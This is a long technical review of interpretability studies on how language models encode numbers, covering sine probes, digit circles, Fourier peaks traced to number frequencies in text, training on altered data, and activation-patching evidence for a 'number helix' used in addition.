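Kadlčík and colleagues built a probe that combines many waves. They studied the embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to about 70 billion parameters. All of these models have a separate token for each integer from 0 to 999, so there is only one embedding for 42. An ordinary classifier, which learns separate weights for each possible answer, can't learn to output 42 if that embedding isn't in its training data.

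Their probe gets around this by describing every possible answer with a formula. For each integer i, the researchers compute a list s(i) of sines and cosines of i at many fixed frequencies. The probe then gives each integer the score

score(i) = (W_out·s(i)) · (W_in·x),

where x is the embedding and training sets the two matrices W_in and W_out. W_in reduces the embedding to 100 numbers, W_out does the same for the list of waves, and the score is the dot product of the results. The probe outputs the integer with the highest score. Because s(42) comes from the same formula as s(41) and s(43), the probe can output 42 without having trained on it.

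They compared this probe with three others: a linear regression, a regression on the logarithm, and a probe with the same two matrices in which s(i) holds the binary digits of i instead of waves. In each of 20 rounds, they trained the probes on 95% of the numbers and tested them on the remaining 5%, with all 1,000 integers as possible answers. The sine probe was consistently the best, and for nearly all models it recovered almost every unseen number exactly. With random vectors, or with the real embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers, accuracy was 0.

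Several waves can recover an exact number when a single straight line can't, because the same error in angle is a smaller error in the number on a wave with a shorter period. Suppose a probe can read each angle to within 10 degrees. On a wave of period 1,000, the error is up to 28, which is small enough to identify the right cycle of a wave of period 100. On that wave, the error is only about 2.8, which is small enough to identify the right cycle of a wave of period 10. There the error is less than 0.3, so rounding gives the exact integer. A single line with an error of 28 could only narrow the number to roughly 370.

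Kadlčík and colleagues present their result as contradicting Zhu and colleagues' claim that models encode numbers linearly. The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because the sine probe also computes each score as a linear function of the embedding, and only the choice of the highest score is nonlinear. The two groups disagree about whether to look for a steady increase or a set of waves along directions in the embedding space.

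OLMo 2 32B was the exception, as its number embeddings showed little regularity and the sine probe performed poorly on them. Yet it got only 0.05% of the sums wrong, fewer than any other model tested except Phi 4. Models therefore don't need regular waves in their embeddings to add exactly. OLMo may encode numbers in a way that none of the four probes fits, or it may build a regular code in its first layers.

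For the other models, Kadlčík and colleagues checked whether addition errors tended to involve numbers that the sine probe also misread.

| Model | Wrong sums | Share of the wrong sums with a misread number |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 5% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8% |

They say that imprecise embeddings explain a large portion of the errors, but in the Llama models the share is at most 8%. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, and of these only the number 4 is in the range used for the addition questions. It appears in about 0.4% of all possible pairs but accounts for 5% of the errors, more than ten times the share expected by chance. Misread numbers seem to be harder to add, but there are too few of them to explain most errors.

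A small experiment supports this. Kadlčík and colleagues kept the probe for Llama 3 1B fixed and adjusted only the model's embeddings of the four misread tokens until the probe read them correctly. On problems with one of the four numbers as an input or the answer, the model's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. The model was never trained on these problems, so moving the embeddings toward the pattern of the other numbers evidently made them easier for it to use. Still, the test covers four tokens in one small model, and most of the errors with these tokens remained.

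### The same waves across models and layers

If each model represented numbers in its own way, we could infer little about the others from a result on Llama. In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the same three families. They published a revised version in 2026 as *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*.

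The researchers computed the similarity of every pair of numbers within each model and correlated these similarities between models. The correlations were higher than for 1,000 random tokens that all the models share, although Phi's embeddings matched the others less well. The researchers also ranked the frequencies in each model's Fourier spectrum by strength, and the 63 strongest, out of about 500, were the same in all the models. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that still gave perfect agreement, so the perfect agreement is not itself a finding. But two random selections of 63 frequencies would share only about 8, so the overlap is far beyond chance. The models all learned from similar text, so the overlap doesn't show that they use these waves in the same way.

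Embeddings are only the input to a model, and later layers could replace the waves with something else. Štefánik and colleagues therefore trained sine probes on the hidden states at number tokens. They used about 700,000 passages from recipes, legal documents with dates, medical codes and mathematical word problems. They replaced the numbers with random integers, so the surrounding words couldn't help the probe guess them. Across the layers of six models, the probes recovered unseen numbers with more than 70% accuracy in all but three cases, and with more than 90% accuracy in most. The low scores came mainly from the first and last layers.

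Probes also worked on layers they had not trained on. A probe trained on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B read numbers very well in nearby layers, again except for the first and last. Štefánik and colleagues also trained probes on all layers but one. In three models, these probes were 95% to 100% accurate on the omitted layer when it was an intermediate one. This is partly expected, because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so much of a hidden state passes unchanged to the next layer. The team's measurements inside the layers point to the same cause. The attention step, which brings in information from other positions, largely disrupted the wave pattern in its output, while the running sum preserved it.

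Probes trained on addition questions worked well on other addition questions but lost accuracy on ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked about equally well on both. A probe trained on only one kind of prompt can apparently pick up features of the prompt along with features of the number. Yuchi and colleagues suspected the same of their regression probes. The same caution applies to Levy and Geva's probes, which were trained only on bare numerals.

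### Does the probe find the waves or supply them?

A probe that contains sine waves might detect waves in the model, or it might use its own waves to describe some other pattern. Any arrangement of 1,000 points can be written as a sum of enough sines and cosines, so a good fit is not yet evidence that the model itself represents numbers with waves. In controls that Kadlčík and colleagues ran, the probe failed on shuffled embeddings, so it could not have produced the right numbers on its own. This shows that the embeddings follow some rule tied to value, but not that the rule involves waves. The probe with binary digits is better evidence for waves, because it had the same two matrices and did worse.

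Slow waves need the most cautious interpretation. Karkada and colleagues showed that smooth co-occurrence statistics along a line are enough to produce them, so a slow wave across the numbers from 0 to 999 can be just a number line in a different form. This doesn't explain waves with periods of exactly 10, 5 and 2, which are therefore much better evidence of a code based on decimal digits.

Digit circles raise a similar problem. Suppose a model stores each of the ten digits along its own direction. A linear map can send these directions to any ten points in a plane, including points evenly spaced around a circle. The circular probe would then read every digit perfectly, but the circle would exist only in the probe. One could check for this by training the probe with the digits in a scrambled order around the circle (0, 7, 3, 9 and so on). If it did equally well, its accuracy would not be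 evidence that the model arranges the digits in order around a circle. Levy and Geva don't report such a test.

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, sums of two three-digit numbers and tried to read the first digit of its answer from the hidden state at the equals sign. A circular probe reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers. A small neural network did as well, and so did a logistic classifier, which learns a separate direction for each digit, so the digit can be read without assuming a circle. But an ordinary linear regression did badly in every layer. If the model had ten separate directions, a regression should have worked too, because the digit would be a weighted sum of the ten. Its failure favours a circle. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the regression has to be roughly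 twice as precise to round to the right digit.

Sun and colleagues also applied principal component analysis, which doesn't use the digit labels, and found the digits in a circular layout in layer 25 of 26, though not in layer 15. This is good evidence that the probe didn't create the shape. It is less clear that the shape is a full circle, in which 9 would lie next to 0. The sums in this analysis ran from 200 to 999, so the first digit was never 0 or 1, and an arc from 2 to 9 could also be a bent number line. Levy and Geva found half circles in layer 2 of Llama 3 8B, one for all the numbers and one for those below 100.

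A probe could do the arithmetic itself, just as it could impose the geometry it appears to find. Sun and colleagues' probes read the first digit of the correct sum with more than 90% accuracy, even though the model had answered half of the questions wrongly. The probes might have read the two inputs and added them. To check, the researchers trained neural-network probes to read each input digit at layer 5, and these were 88% to 100% accurate. The correct sum became readable only in much later layers. If the probes had done the addition, they should have been able to do it at layer 5, so the model seems to do most of it.

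*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reduces the probe's freedom further by testing one period at a time. For each period up to 150, two linear probes are trained to predict the sine and cosine of the sum a + b at that period from a Llama model's hidden state just before the answer. The waves appear from around layer 15, where interventions suggest the model also combines the two inputs and begins to compute the sum. Each period gets a separate score, so one can check whether 10 does better than 9 or 11. If the hidden state identified each sum without any regular pattern, all periods should be about equally easy to learn.

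The comparison of bases is still the strongest argument that the probes find real structure in the models' vectors. The probes for bases 9, 10 and 11 have the same form and need the same number of digits, with nearly the same precision per digit. Only base 10 worked, reaching 91% and 92%, while the other bases reached 12% or less. If the circles existed only in the probes, the results would not depend on the base in this way. This shows that the vectors are organised around decimal digits, whether or not each digit lies on a true circle.

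Some of the misreadings, on the other hand, come from the probe. In their revised version, Štefánik and colleagues used a probe that learns its own periods, and tested it on the days of the week and the months. They trained it on all but one item and tested it on the one left out. In every model, it got six of the seven days and 11 of the 12 months right, and missed only the first in the list, Monday or January. When they reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead. Because the error followed the position in the list, they suspect that the probe has a blind spot at zero. The number 0 was also one of the four that the earlier sine probe misread in Llama 3 1B, and that error may be due more to the probe than to the embedding.

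Even real waves may carry only part of the numerical information a model uses. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 12B while it answered additions and subtractions with results below 100. They looked for a set of 22 directions in the hidden state such that swapping the values along them between two questions also swaps the answers. Then they kept only the 11 directions that best matched sine and cosine waves. These recovered 84% of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma. Juan and colleagues conclude that newer multimodal models, which process images as well as text, spread their numerical information more widely. But the two models also split numbers differently. Llama writes 52 as one token, so it has to compute both digits at once, while Gemma writes it as two and can compute the second digit at the next step.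 The comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

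## Where the structure comes from: number counts in text and controlled training

Models from different developers have waves with the same periods in their number vectors, and several of them space numbers roughly logarithmically. All of them learned from text that people wrote, so researchers look for the cause in that text. Some count how often people write each number and compare the counts with the vectors. Others train models on text they have altered in a known way and check which patterns remain. Altering the text gives better evidence, because it can separate properties that always go together in ordinary text.

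### How often people write each number

People write small numbers far more often than large ones. Dehaene and Mehler's *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words* (1992) compared seven languages or cultures and found that frequency falls as numbers get larger, with local peaks at numbers such as 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100.

*The compositional nature of number concepts* (Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2025) repeated the count for the number words from 1 to 99 in six European languages, using Google's database of digitised books. Frequency fell roughly as 1/n², so a number ten times as large appeared about a hundredth as often. The pattern hardly differed between languages, with correlations of at least 0.97 between any two on a logarithmic scale. Numbers written in digits followed nearly the same pattern.

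Multiples of 10 were the most over-represented for their size, followed by multiples of 5, and then by multiples of 3 and 2. Multiples of 7 had no advantage. A general preference for the word "four" or "six" can't explain all of this, because writers use 24 more often than 26 but 36 more often than 34. Pajot and colleagues suggest that people find numbers built from small factors easier to think about.

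Cacioli instead counted numbers written in digits on the web, and found 6,046,515 mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents. Frequency fell only as 1/n^0.77, so a number ten times as large was about six times as rare. The two counts cover different ranges and kinds of text, and the difference in their results suggests that no single exponent describes all written language. Some numbers are also common because of what they refer to. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* cites findings that people mention recent years, such as 2021, more often than distant ones, such as 1788.

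Dehaene and Mehler considered four explanations for the decline, including sampling errors and the frequency of small groups in the world. They favoured a psychological one, in which people have a less precise sense of large numbers and so use them less. Rinaldi and Marelli reached a similar conclusion from word vectors. They predicted the ratio between two number words from the distance between their vectors and the variance of the entries within each vector, and accounted for 80% of the variation in English. The pattern also appeared in eight other languages, including Chinese, Hindi and the constructed language Esperanto. The same method accounted for only 25% of the variation for months and 11% to 37% for days of the week, so a fixed order alone does not produce the pattern.

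Word frequency could still explain much of it, since frequency alone predicts the ratio almost as well. The variance within a vector is also closely related to the vector's length, which in word2vec depends partly on how often the word occurs.

Language models are trained on the same text whichever explanation is right. But if people's sense of number shaped that text, a model's logarithmic number line could come partly from the human one.

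### From frequency to logarithmic spacing

Neuroscientists have an argument, called efficient coding, for why such frequencies should lead to logarithmic spacing. Suppose a system places each number n at a position x(n) on a line of limited length, with the same amount of noise everywhere. To convey as much information as possible, it should use all parts of the line equally often. Common numbers therefore need more room, in proportion to their frequency p(n):

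dx/dn ∝ p(n).

If p(n) is proportional to 1/n, then x(n) is proportional to log n. The numbers from 1 to 10 then take up as much room as those from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. Because the noise is the same everywhere, the system's ability to distinguish two numbers depends on their ratio, which is Weber's law.

Other exponents give other spacings. If frequency falls as 1/n^0.77, as in Cacioli's count, the same rule makes x grow as n^0.23, and the stretch from 100 to 1,000 gets nearly three times as much room as the stretch from 1 to 10. If frequency falls as 1/n², as in the books, the stretch from 1 to 10 gets ten times as much room as the stretch from 10 to 100. Cacioli cites a theoretical framework in which any exponent from 0.5 to 1.5 leads to approximately logarithmic compression. But Cacioli fitted a power of about 0.01 to the models' hidden states, which is much stronger compression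 than the 0.23 this rule predicts.

The prediction also depends on the system's goal. If the goal is to minimize the average squared error in n, the space given to each number should be proportional to the cube root of its frequency. Logarithmic spacing would then require frequencies that fall as 1/n³.

It's also unclear whether the argument applies to language models. It assumes the system has limited capacity, whereas a model's vectors have thousands of entries. Cacioli suggests the capacity for numbers may still be limited, because they share those entries with everything else the model represents. Training also rewards predicting the next token, which is a different goal from preserving information about n.

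One comparison supports an origin in ordinary text. Llama 3 8B showed logarithmic spacing at least as clearly before it was trained to follow instructions (R² = 0.88) as afterward (R² = 0.86). Cacioli acknowledges that the rest of the evidence is correlational, having measured how often numbers occur and how models space them without changing the frequencies to see whether the spacing would change too. A direct test would be to train the same model on text in which large numbers are as common as small ones.

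### Why a peak doesn't make the last digit readable

The preference for round numbers also affects the Fourier spectrum, which measures how strongly a set of values repeats at each period. A spike at every tenth number is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. The spectrum of number counts in text therefore has peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, even though no model is involved.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues find the same peaks in every model they examine, including transformers (the design behind most large language models), alternatives such as Mamba and xLSTM, and older word vectors. They also prove that these peaks don't imply that a model sorts numbers by their last digit.

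Their theorem concerns remainder classes. For a period T, each class contains all numbers that leave the same remainder after division by T, so for T = 10 there is one class for each last digit. With F(T) as the strength of the wave of period T, they add up the power of all waves that fit a whole number of times into T:

Φ_T = ‖F(T)‖² + ‖F(T/2)‖² + … + ‖F(T/(T − 1))‖².

This sum, divided by the number of embeddings, equals the spread of the class averages around the overall average. The theorem has two parts:

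- If Φ_T is zero, all classes have the same average, and no linear probe can identify the remainder better than chance.
- Φ_T can be as large as one likes while every linear probe stays within an arbitrarily small margin of chance.

Power at these periods is therefore necessary but not sufficient for reading the remainder. It is necessary for probes fitted by logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues use, but not for every linear rule. For example, if one class lies at −1, −1 and 2 and the other at 1, 1 and −2, both average zero, yet a cut at zero classifies four of the six points correctly.

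To prove the second part, they write each number as n = r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T below n. For T = 10, 78 has r = 8 and m = 7. The embedding is then a single number,

e(n) = A·r + B·m.

A sets the distance between classes, and B spreads out the members of each class. Every class contains the same values of m, so B shifts all class averages equally and doesn't affect Φ_T.

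Suppose n runs from 0 to 999 and A = 5. If B is 0.03, the numbers ending in 7 lie between 35 and 38 and those ending in 8 between 40 and 43, so a linear probe can separate the last digits perfectly. If B is 50, then e(n) = 5n, an ordinary number line along which the last digits cycle from 0 to 9. A linear probe with ten classes can cut a line into at most ten intervals, and every long interval contains all ten digits in equal numbers. The probe can therefore classify at most 109 of the 1,000 numbers correctly, even though Φ_T is unchanged.

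This example proves a statement about power, not about a visible peak. On an evenly spaced number line, the periods next to 10 have almost the same power as 10 itself, so no peak stands out there. In a more realistic case, where random noise with standard deviation 100 replaces B·m, the peak at period 10 is about seven times as high as its surroundings, but the best linear probe gets only about 12% of the last digits right. So the spectrum can have a clear peak even when a linear probe can't reliably read the digits. The probe's accuracy depends on how far apart the classes are compared with the scatter inside them, and the spectrum doesn't show in which directions that scatter lies.

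### Training on altered text

To find out what makes the digits readable, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using the Llama 3 tokenizer. They then trained linear probes to read remainders from the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. Probe scores are Cohen's kappa in percent, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They also changed the training data in several ways, each removing one kind of information.

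| Training data | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| One number per segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped in from other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number drawn at random | chance |

A score of 85.4 means that the probe gets about 87% of the last digits right, and 28.8 means about 36%.

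In the last version, Fu and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, keeping the overall frequencies the same, so the surrounding text gave no clue to which number it was. The Fourier peaks were nearly the same as with the original text, but the probe could no longer recover the last digit. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but recovering the last digit requires information from context.

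Both words and other numbers provide that information. In the swapped version, the numbers come from other documents but stay in their original order, so they keep their relation to neighbouring numbers and lose their relation to the words. This lowered the score to 28.8, still well above chance. In the one-number version, Fu and colleagues divided the text halfway between successive numbers and prevented the model from using anything outside the current segment, so each number kept its nearby words but lost the other numbers. The score was 45.0. The words around a number can plausibly help predict its last digit, since round numbers often follow "about" and many prices end in 9.

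Dividing the text at every number also shortens the passage the model can use, so the comparison between words and numbers is imperfect. Windows of only eight tokens, which can contain more than one number, gave a slightly higher score of 51.7. Some of the drop to 45.0 may therefore come from missing words rather than missing numbers.

With the original text, the score was 96.1 for odd versus even, 63.5 for the remainder after division by 5, and 34.9 for the remainder after division by 4. Scores for 3, 7 and 9 were near chance. The score for 4 reflects little more than the distinction between odd and even, because a probe that used only this distinction and otherwise picked at random would score about 33. Division by 5 scored lower than division by 10, although the last digit determines both remainders. A linear probe for 5 has to put numbers ending in 3 and 8 into the same class, even though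 one group is odd and the other even.

### Which models learn it

The network's design also matters. Fu and colleagues trained other architectures on the same text using two optimizers, Muon and AdamW, which are rules for adjusting the parameters during training.

| Architecture | Last digit, Muon | Last digit, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
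| LSTM | not tested | chance |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recent designs that process text in sequence with a compact memory, and the LSTM is an older design of the same general kind. The LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but the classes were about a hundred times less separable by the measure Fu and colleagues used. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw number counts, so the LSTM seems to have learned little about numbers beyond how often they appear.

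Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised the score from chance to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd versus even. Word2vec scored 29.3 for the last digit on the same text, so even simple co-occurrence statistics contain some information about it.

Existing large models go much further. Fu and colleagues ran the same probes on eight of them, including these five:

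| Model | Parameters | Division by 10 | Division by 3 | Division by 9 | Division by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.9 | −3.5 | −6.9 | −9.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3 billion | 99.8 | 34.3 | −2.9 | −7.1 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.9 | 99.4 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 10.5 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99.9 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

The last digit is almost perfectly readable in all the models. The remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9, which depend on the whole number, are readable only in some of the larger models. The embeddings of DeepSeek-V3 therefore contain regularities that a code for the last digit alone can't produce. Model size isn't the only factor, since Mamba 2.8B scored 99.4 for division by 3 and the larger Falcon-Mamba 7B only 48.5. The small models in the controlled experiments may be a poor guide to everything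 that large ones learn.

Fu and colleagues also probed the hidden states for numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens. Llama 3 8B scored 92.1 for the last three digits. The last token of a six-digit number consists of exactly those digits, which makes the score less impressive.

To test whether readable digits help with arithmetic, the researchers trained two of the small models further on addition. The model that had learned from the original text improved faster than the one that had learned from random numbers. But the second model lacked much more than separable last digits. It had never seen a number in a meaningful context, so the comparison is weak evidence that the digits themselves made the difference.

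### Training on addition alone

A model can also learn periodic features without any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch only on addition problems, with two random starting points for each optimizer. When the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into tokens of up to three digits, the probes recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in every run. When every number and sum was below 1,000, and so fit in one token, the probes' scores stayed near chance, and the Fourier peaks varied with the optimizer and the starting point.

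The difference comes from carrying. In 123,600 + 200,700, the last three digits add up to 1,300, so the model has to write 300 and carry 1. For each output token, it must compute

c_i = (a_i + b_i + carry) mod 1000,

where a_i and b_i are the matching groups of digits in the two inputs, and "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. The factors of 1,000 are all 2s and 5s, which favours waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The models also use the same vectors to read numbers and to choose the output, so this requirement acts directly on the embeddings.

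Single-token sums never pass 999 and never wrap around, so they would be the same if the model were computing remainders after division by 1,111. Training therefore does not favor periods that fit the decimal system.

The single-token task also had only about 500,000 different sums, and some runs never learned to solve new ones. With AdamW, only one of the two starting points led to a model that generalised. To separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of the task, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. One splits numbers into groups of three digits, and the other has a separate token for nearly every six-digit number. Only the first produced the decimal features. This supports their explanation, although the second tokenizer also gives the model far fewer examples of each token.

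They then tested whether the periods depend on the numeral system by training models on six-digit addition in different bases. Training in base 10 made the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 readable, and training in base 15 did the same for 3, 5 and 15. Models trained in base 16 had peaks at arbitrary periods and scored at chance. So the periods depend on how people write numbers.

For base 16, Fu and colleagues point to the Chinese remainder theorem. A decimal digit is determined by its remainders after division by 2 and by 5. For example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. Remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine a base-15 digit in the same way. But 16 is a power of 2, so any two smaller numbers that multiply to 16 are both even. A model trained in base 16 therefore can't divide the problem into two independent parts.

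This doesn't fully explain the failure. In base 16, as in base 10, whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether its inputs are odd or even, so parity should be just as useful. Base 16 also requires the model to compute a remainder for each output token, the same requirement that explains the decimal result.

### Circles and curves from co-occurrence

The altered texts show that context makes digits readable, but not how context produces a particular shape. Karkada and colleagues explain this for words whose co-occurrence depends only on how far apart they are in a sequence. The shape is a circle if the sequence returns to its start and an open curve otherwise.

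Months repeat in a cycle, so if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, each row of the month table is the previous row shifted by one place. The main patterns in such a table come in pairs, a sine and a cosine with the same period and strength, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Years don't wrap around, so their waves don't form equal pairs, and the plot is an open, bent curve. The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 followed the predicted curve, with kinks around the two world wars. So many Wikipedia articles discuss the war years that co-occurrence there doesn't depend on distance alone.

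Months in real text are only approximately symmetric too. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports a circle of months from a Wikipedia sample of just 17 million words. The circle's two leading patterns had strengths of 2.17 and 1.59, which would be equal if the symmetry were exact.

The circle of months still appeared after Karkada and colleagues deleted all month–month entries, which are only 144 of the 625 million entries in their table. Seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

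The theory also helps explain why linear probes recover approximate values more easily than exact ones. A probe that uses the r strongest waves can reach a squared error roughly proportional to 1/r, so it needs about four times as many waves to halve its typical error.

The theory probably captures the broad ordering of numbers but misses some of the detail. It assumes that no position in the sequence is special, which makes round numbers a problem. The numbers 20 and 30 are as far apart as 23 and 33, but people often use both 20 and 30 as approximations, so they probably appear together more often than their distance predicts. Unequal frequencies are less of a problem, because the formula divides them out.

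Waves of period 10 would fit the theory if numbers ten apart appeared together unusually often. For sequences that wrap around, Karkada and colleagues prove that the strength of each wave reflects how strongly co-occurrence repeats at that period, regardless of exactly how co-occurrence depends on distance. They didn't test whether the co-occurrence of numbers repeats in this way.

Fu and colleagues' random-number experiment shows a clearer limit of the theory. When every number is a random draw, all numbers appear in the same contexts on average, so their rows in the co-occurrence table should be nearly identical. The theory therefore predicts no systematic differences between their vectors. Yet the trained models still had peaks at 2, 5 and 10, which must come from an effect of frequency on training that the theory leaves out.

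Splitting numbers into digits also adds structure. Gemma 2 2B, which splits numbers into single digits, had similar hidden states for 1735, 1835 and 1935. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the shared final digits. A theory based on how often whole years appear together would instead predict hidden states spaced a century apart.

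## Changing the representation during arithmetic: the number helix and rival accounts

A probe can read a number from a model's vectors even if the model never uses that information. Early interventions gave only coarse evidence that models do use it. Zhu and colleagues could push an answer up or down but couldn't set it to a chosen value, and Levy and Geva's digit flips produced exactly the predicted number in at most 15% of cases. Other researchers replaced or filtered larger parts of the number code while models were adding. Their results led to a detailed account of how models add, and to a dispute about whether that account is right.

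### How activation patching works

Activation patching combines two runs of the same model. Suppose the first prompt is "27+68=", which the model answers correctly, and the second is "31+68=". The researcher saves the hidden state at "27" after some layer of the first run, then uses it to replace the corresponding state at "31" during the second run. If the model now outputs 95 instead of 99, the saved state contained the information about 27 needed for the addition, and the later layers used it.

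The answer often doesn't change completely, so researchers usually measure the change in its logit, the score a model gives each token before it converts the scores into probabilities:

LD = logit of 95 with the patch − logit of 95 without it.

Adding x to a token's logit multiplies its probability by e^x relative to any token whose logit stays the same. An effect of 7 therefore multiplies the relative probability of 95 by about 1,100.

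The researcher can also insert a simplified version of the saved state, such as its position on a few circles. If the effect is nearly as large as with the full state, the simplification keeps most of what the model uses. A related method, ablation, removes a component by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. Patching tests whether a component is enough to change the answer, while ablation tests whether the model can still answer correctly without it. The two tests can give different results, for example when the model keeps a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

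### Removing waves from GPT-2 XL

The idea that language models add with waves comes from Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They further trained GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model, on questions like "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:", with numbers up to 260. The model then answered 99.74% of new questions correctly.

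Each of the model's 48 layers adds two vectors to the hidden state, one from attention and one from a feedforward layer, which works on the hidden state at a single position. Zhou and colleagues converted each of these vectors into logits for the numbers from 0 to 520. For 15 + 93, the feedforward layer at layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers. Most feedforward layers also raised the logits of numbers close to 108, the right answer.

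They then split the logits into waves with periods 520/k and divided these into two groups at k = 50. The fast waves have periods of at most 10.4, including 10, 5 and 2, and the slow waves have longer periods. To remove one group, they replaced each vector with the nearest one that contributed none of that group's waves to the logits.

| Waves removed | From attention | From feedforward layers | From both |
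|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% correct | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model needs slow waves mainly from its feedforward layers and fast waves mainly from attention. Without slow waves in the feedforward layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. Without fast waves in attention, answers were off by less than 6. So the slow waves give the answer's rough size, and the fast waves determine its last digit.

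The roles of the attention and feedforward layers overlap, though. Removing fast waves from the feedforward layers alone lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but removing them from both lowered it far more than removing them from attention alone. The feedforward layers therefore also supply information about the last digit, which the model can use when attention doesn't provide it.

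Zhou and colleagues also read a provisional answer from every layer by applying the model's final output step early. Between layers 20 and 30, these answers were often within 10 of the right one but rarely exact, so Zhou and colleagues describe the model as approximating first and refining later. Štefánik and colleagues dispute this because their sine probe could read sums fairly precisely in early layers of other models. Yet in Llama 3.2 3B, their probe's average error also tended to shrink from layer to layer. The final output step is probably a poor tool for reading early layers, so it may make the refinement seem to happen later than it does.

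The waves come from ordinary pre-training. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on addition alone, from random starting weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy, but it showed no strong fast waves and its answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 54% this way. With pre-trained embeddings that were kept fixed during training, it reached 100% from all five random starting points. This shows that something in the embeddings makes exact addition much easier to learn, but it doesn't prove that the waves are responsible, because the embeddings contain other information about numbers too.

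It's also possible that the further training on addition created part of the mechanism in GPT-2 XL. To check models without such training, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) four worked examples in the prompt. The vectors that these models' layers added had peaks near the same periods, and 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of 10. All errors by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also multiples of 10, but there is no internal evidence for these two models.

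### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without training them further. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark first looked at GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers from 0 to 360 after the first layer. Position along the main axis changed almost linearly with the number up to 99, then jumped sharply at 100. Both 99 and 100 are single tokens in GPT-J, so the jump can't come from splitting longer numbers into several tokens. It resembles the jump Cacioli measured between one-digit and two-digit numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space, and restrict their formula to numbers below 100.

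The Fourier spectrum of the same hidden states had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The peak at 2 disappeared when they added a single number, 361, so the spectrum alone is weak evidence for that period. They included it because later tests suggested that the model uses it. They added a period of 100 because that wave was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. Their formula for the hidden state of a number a is

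h(a) = C · B(a), with

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

C is a matrix with one column for each of the nine entries in B(a), and its values come from linear regression. With a single period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, because the point goes around a circle while it moves steadily along a line. With four periods, the point goes around four circles at different speeds. For whole numbers, sin(2πa/2) is always zero, so only eight of the nine entries affect the result.

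To test whether the model uses this code, they replaced GPT-J's real hidden state with the position given by the formula. They compared this with patching in the full state and with three other simplifications: the nine strongest principal components, the circles without the line, and powers of a up to the ninth. Each score is the average logit effect in the best layer.

| Task | Full state | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Powers of a |
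|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
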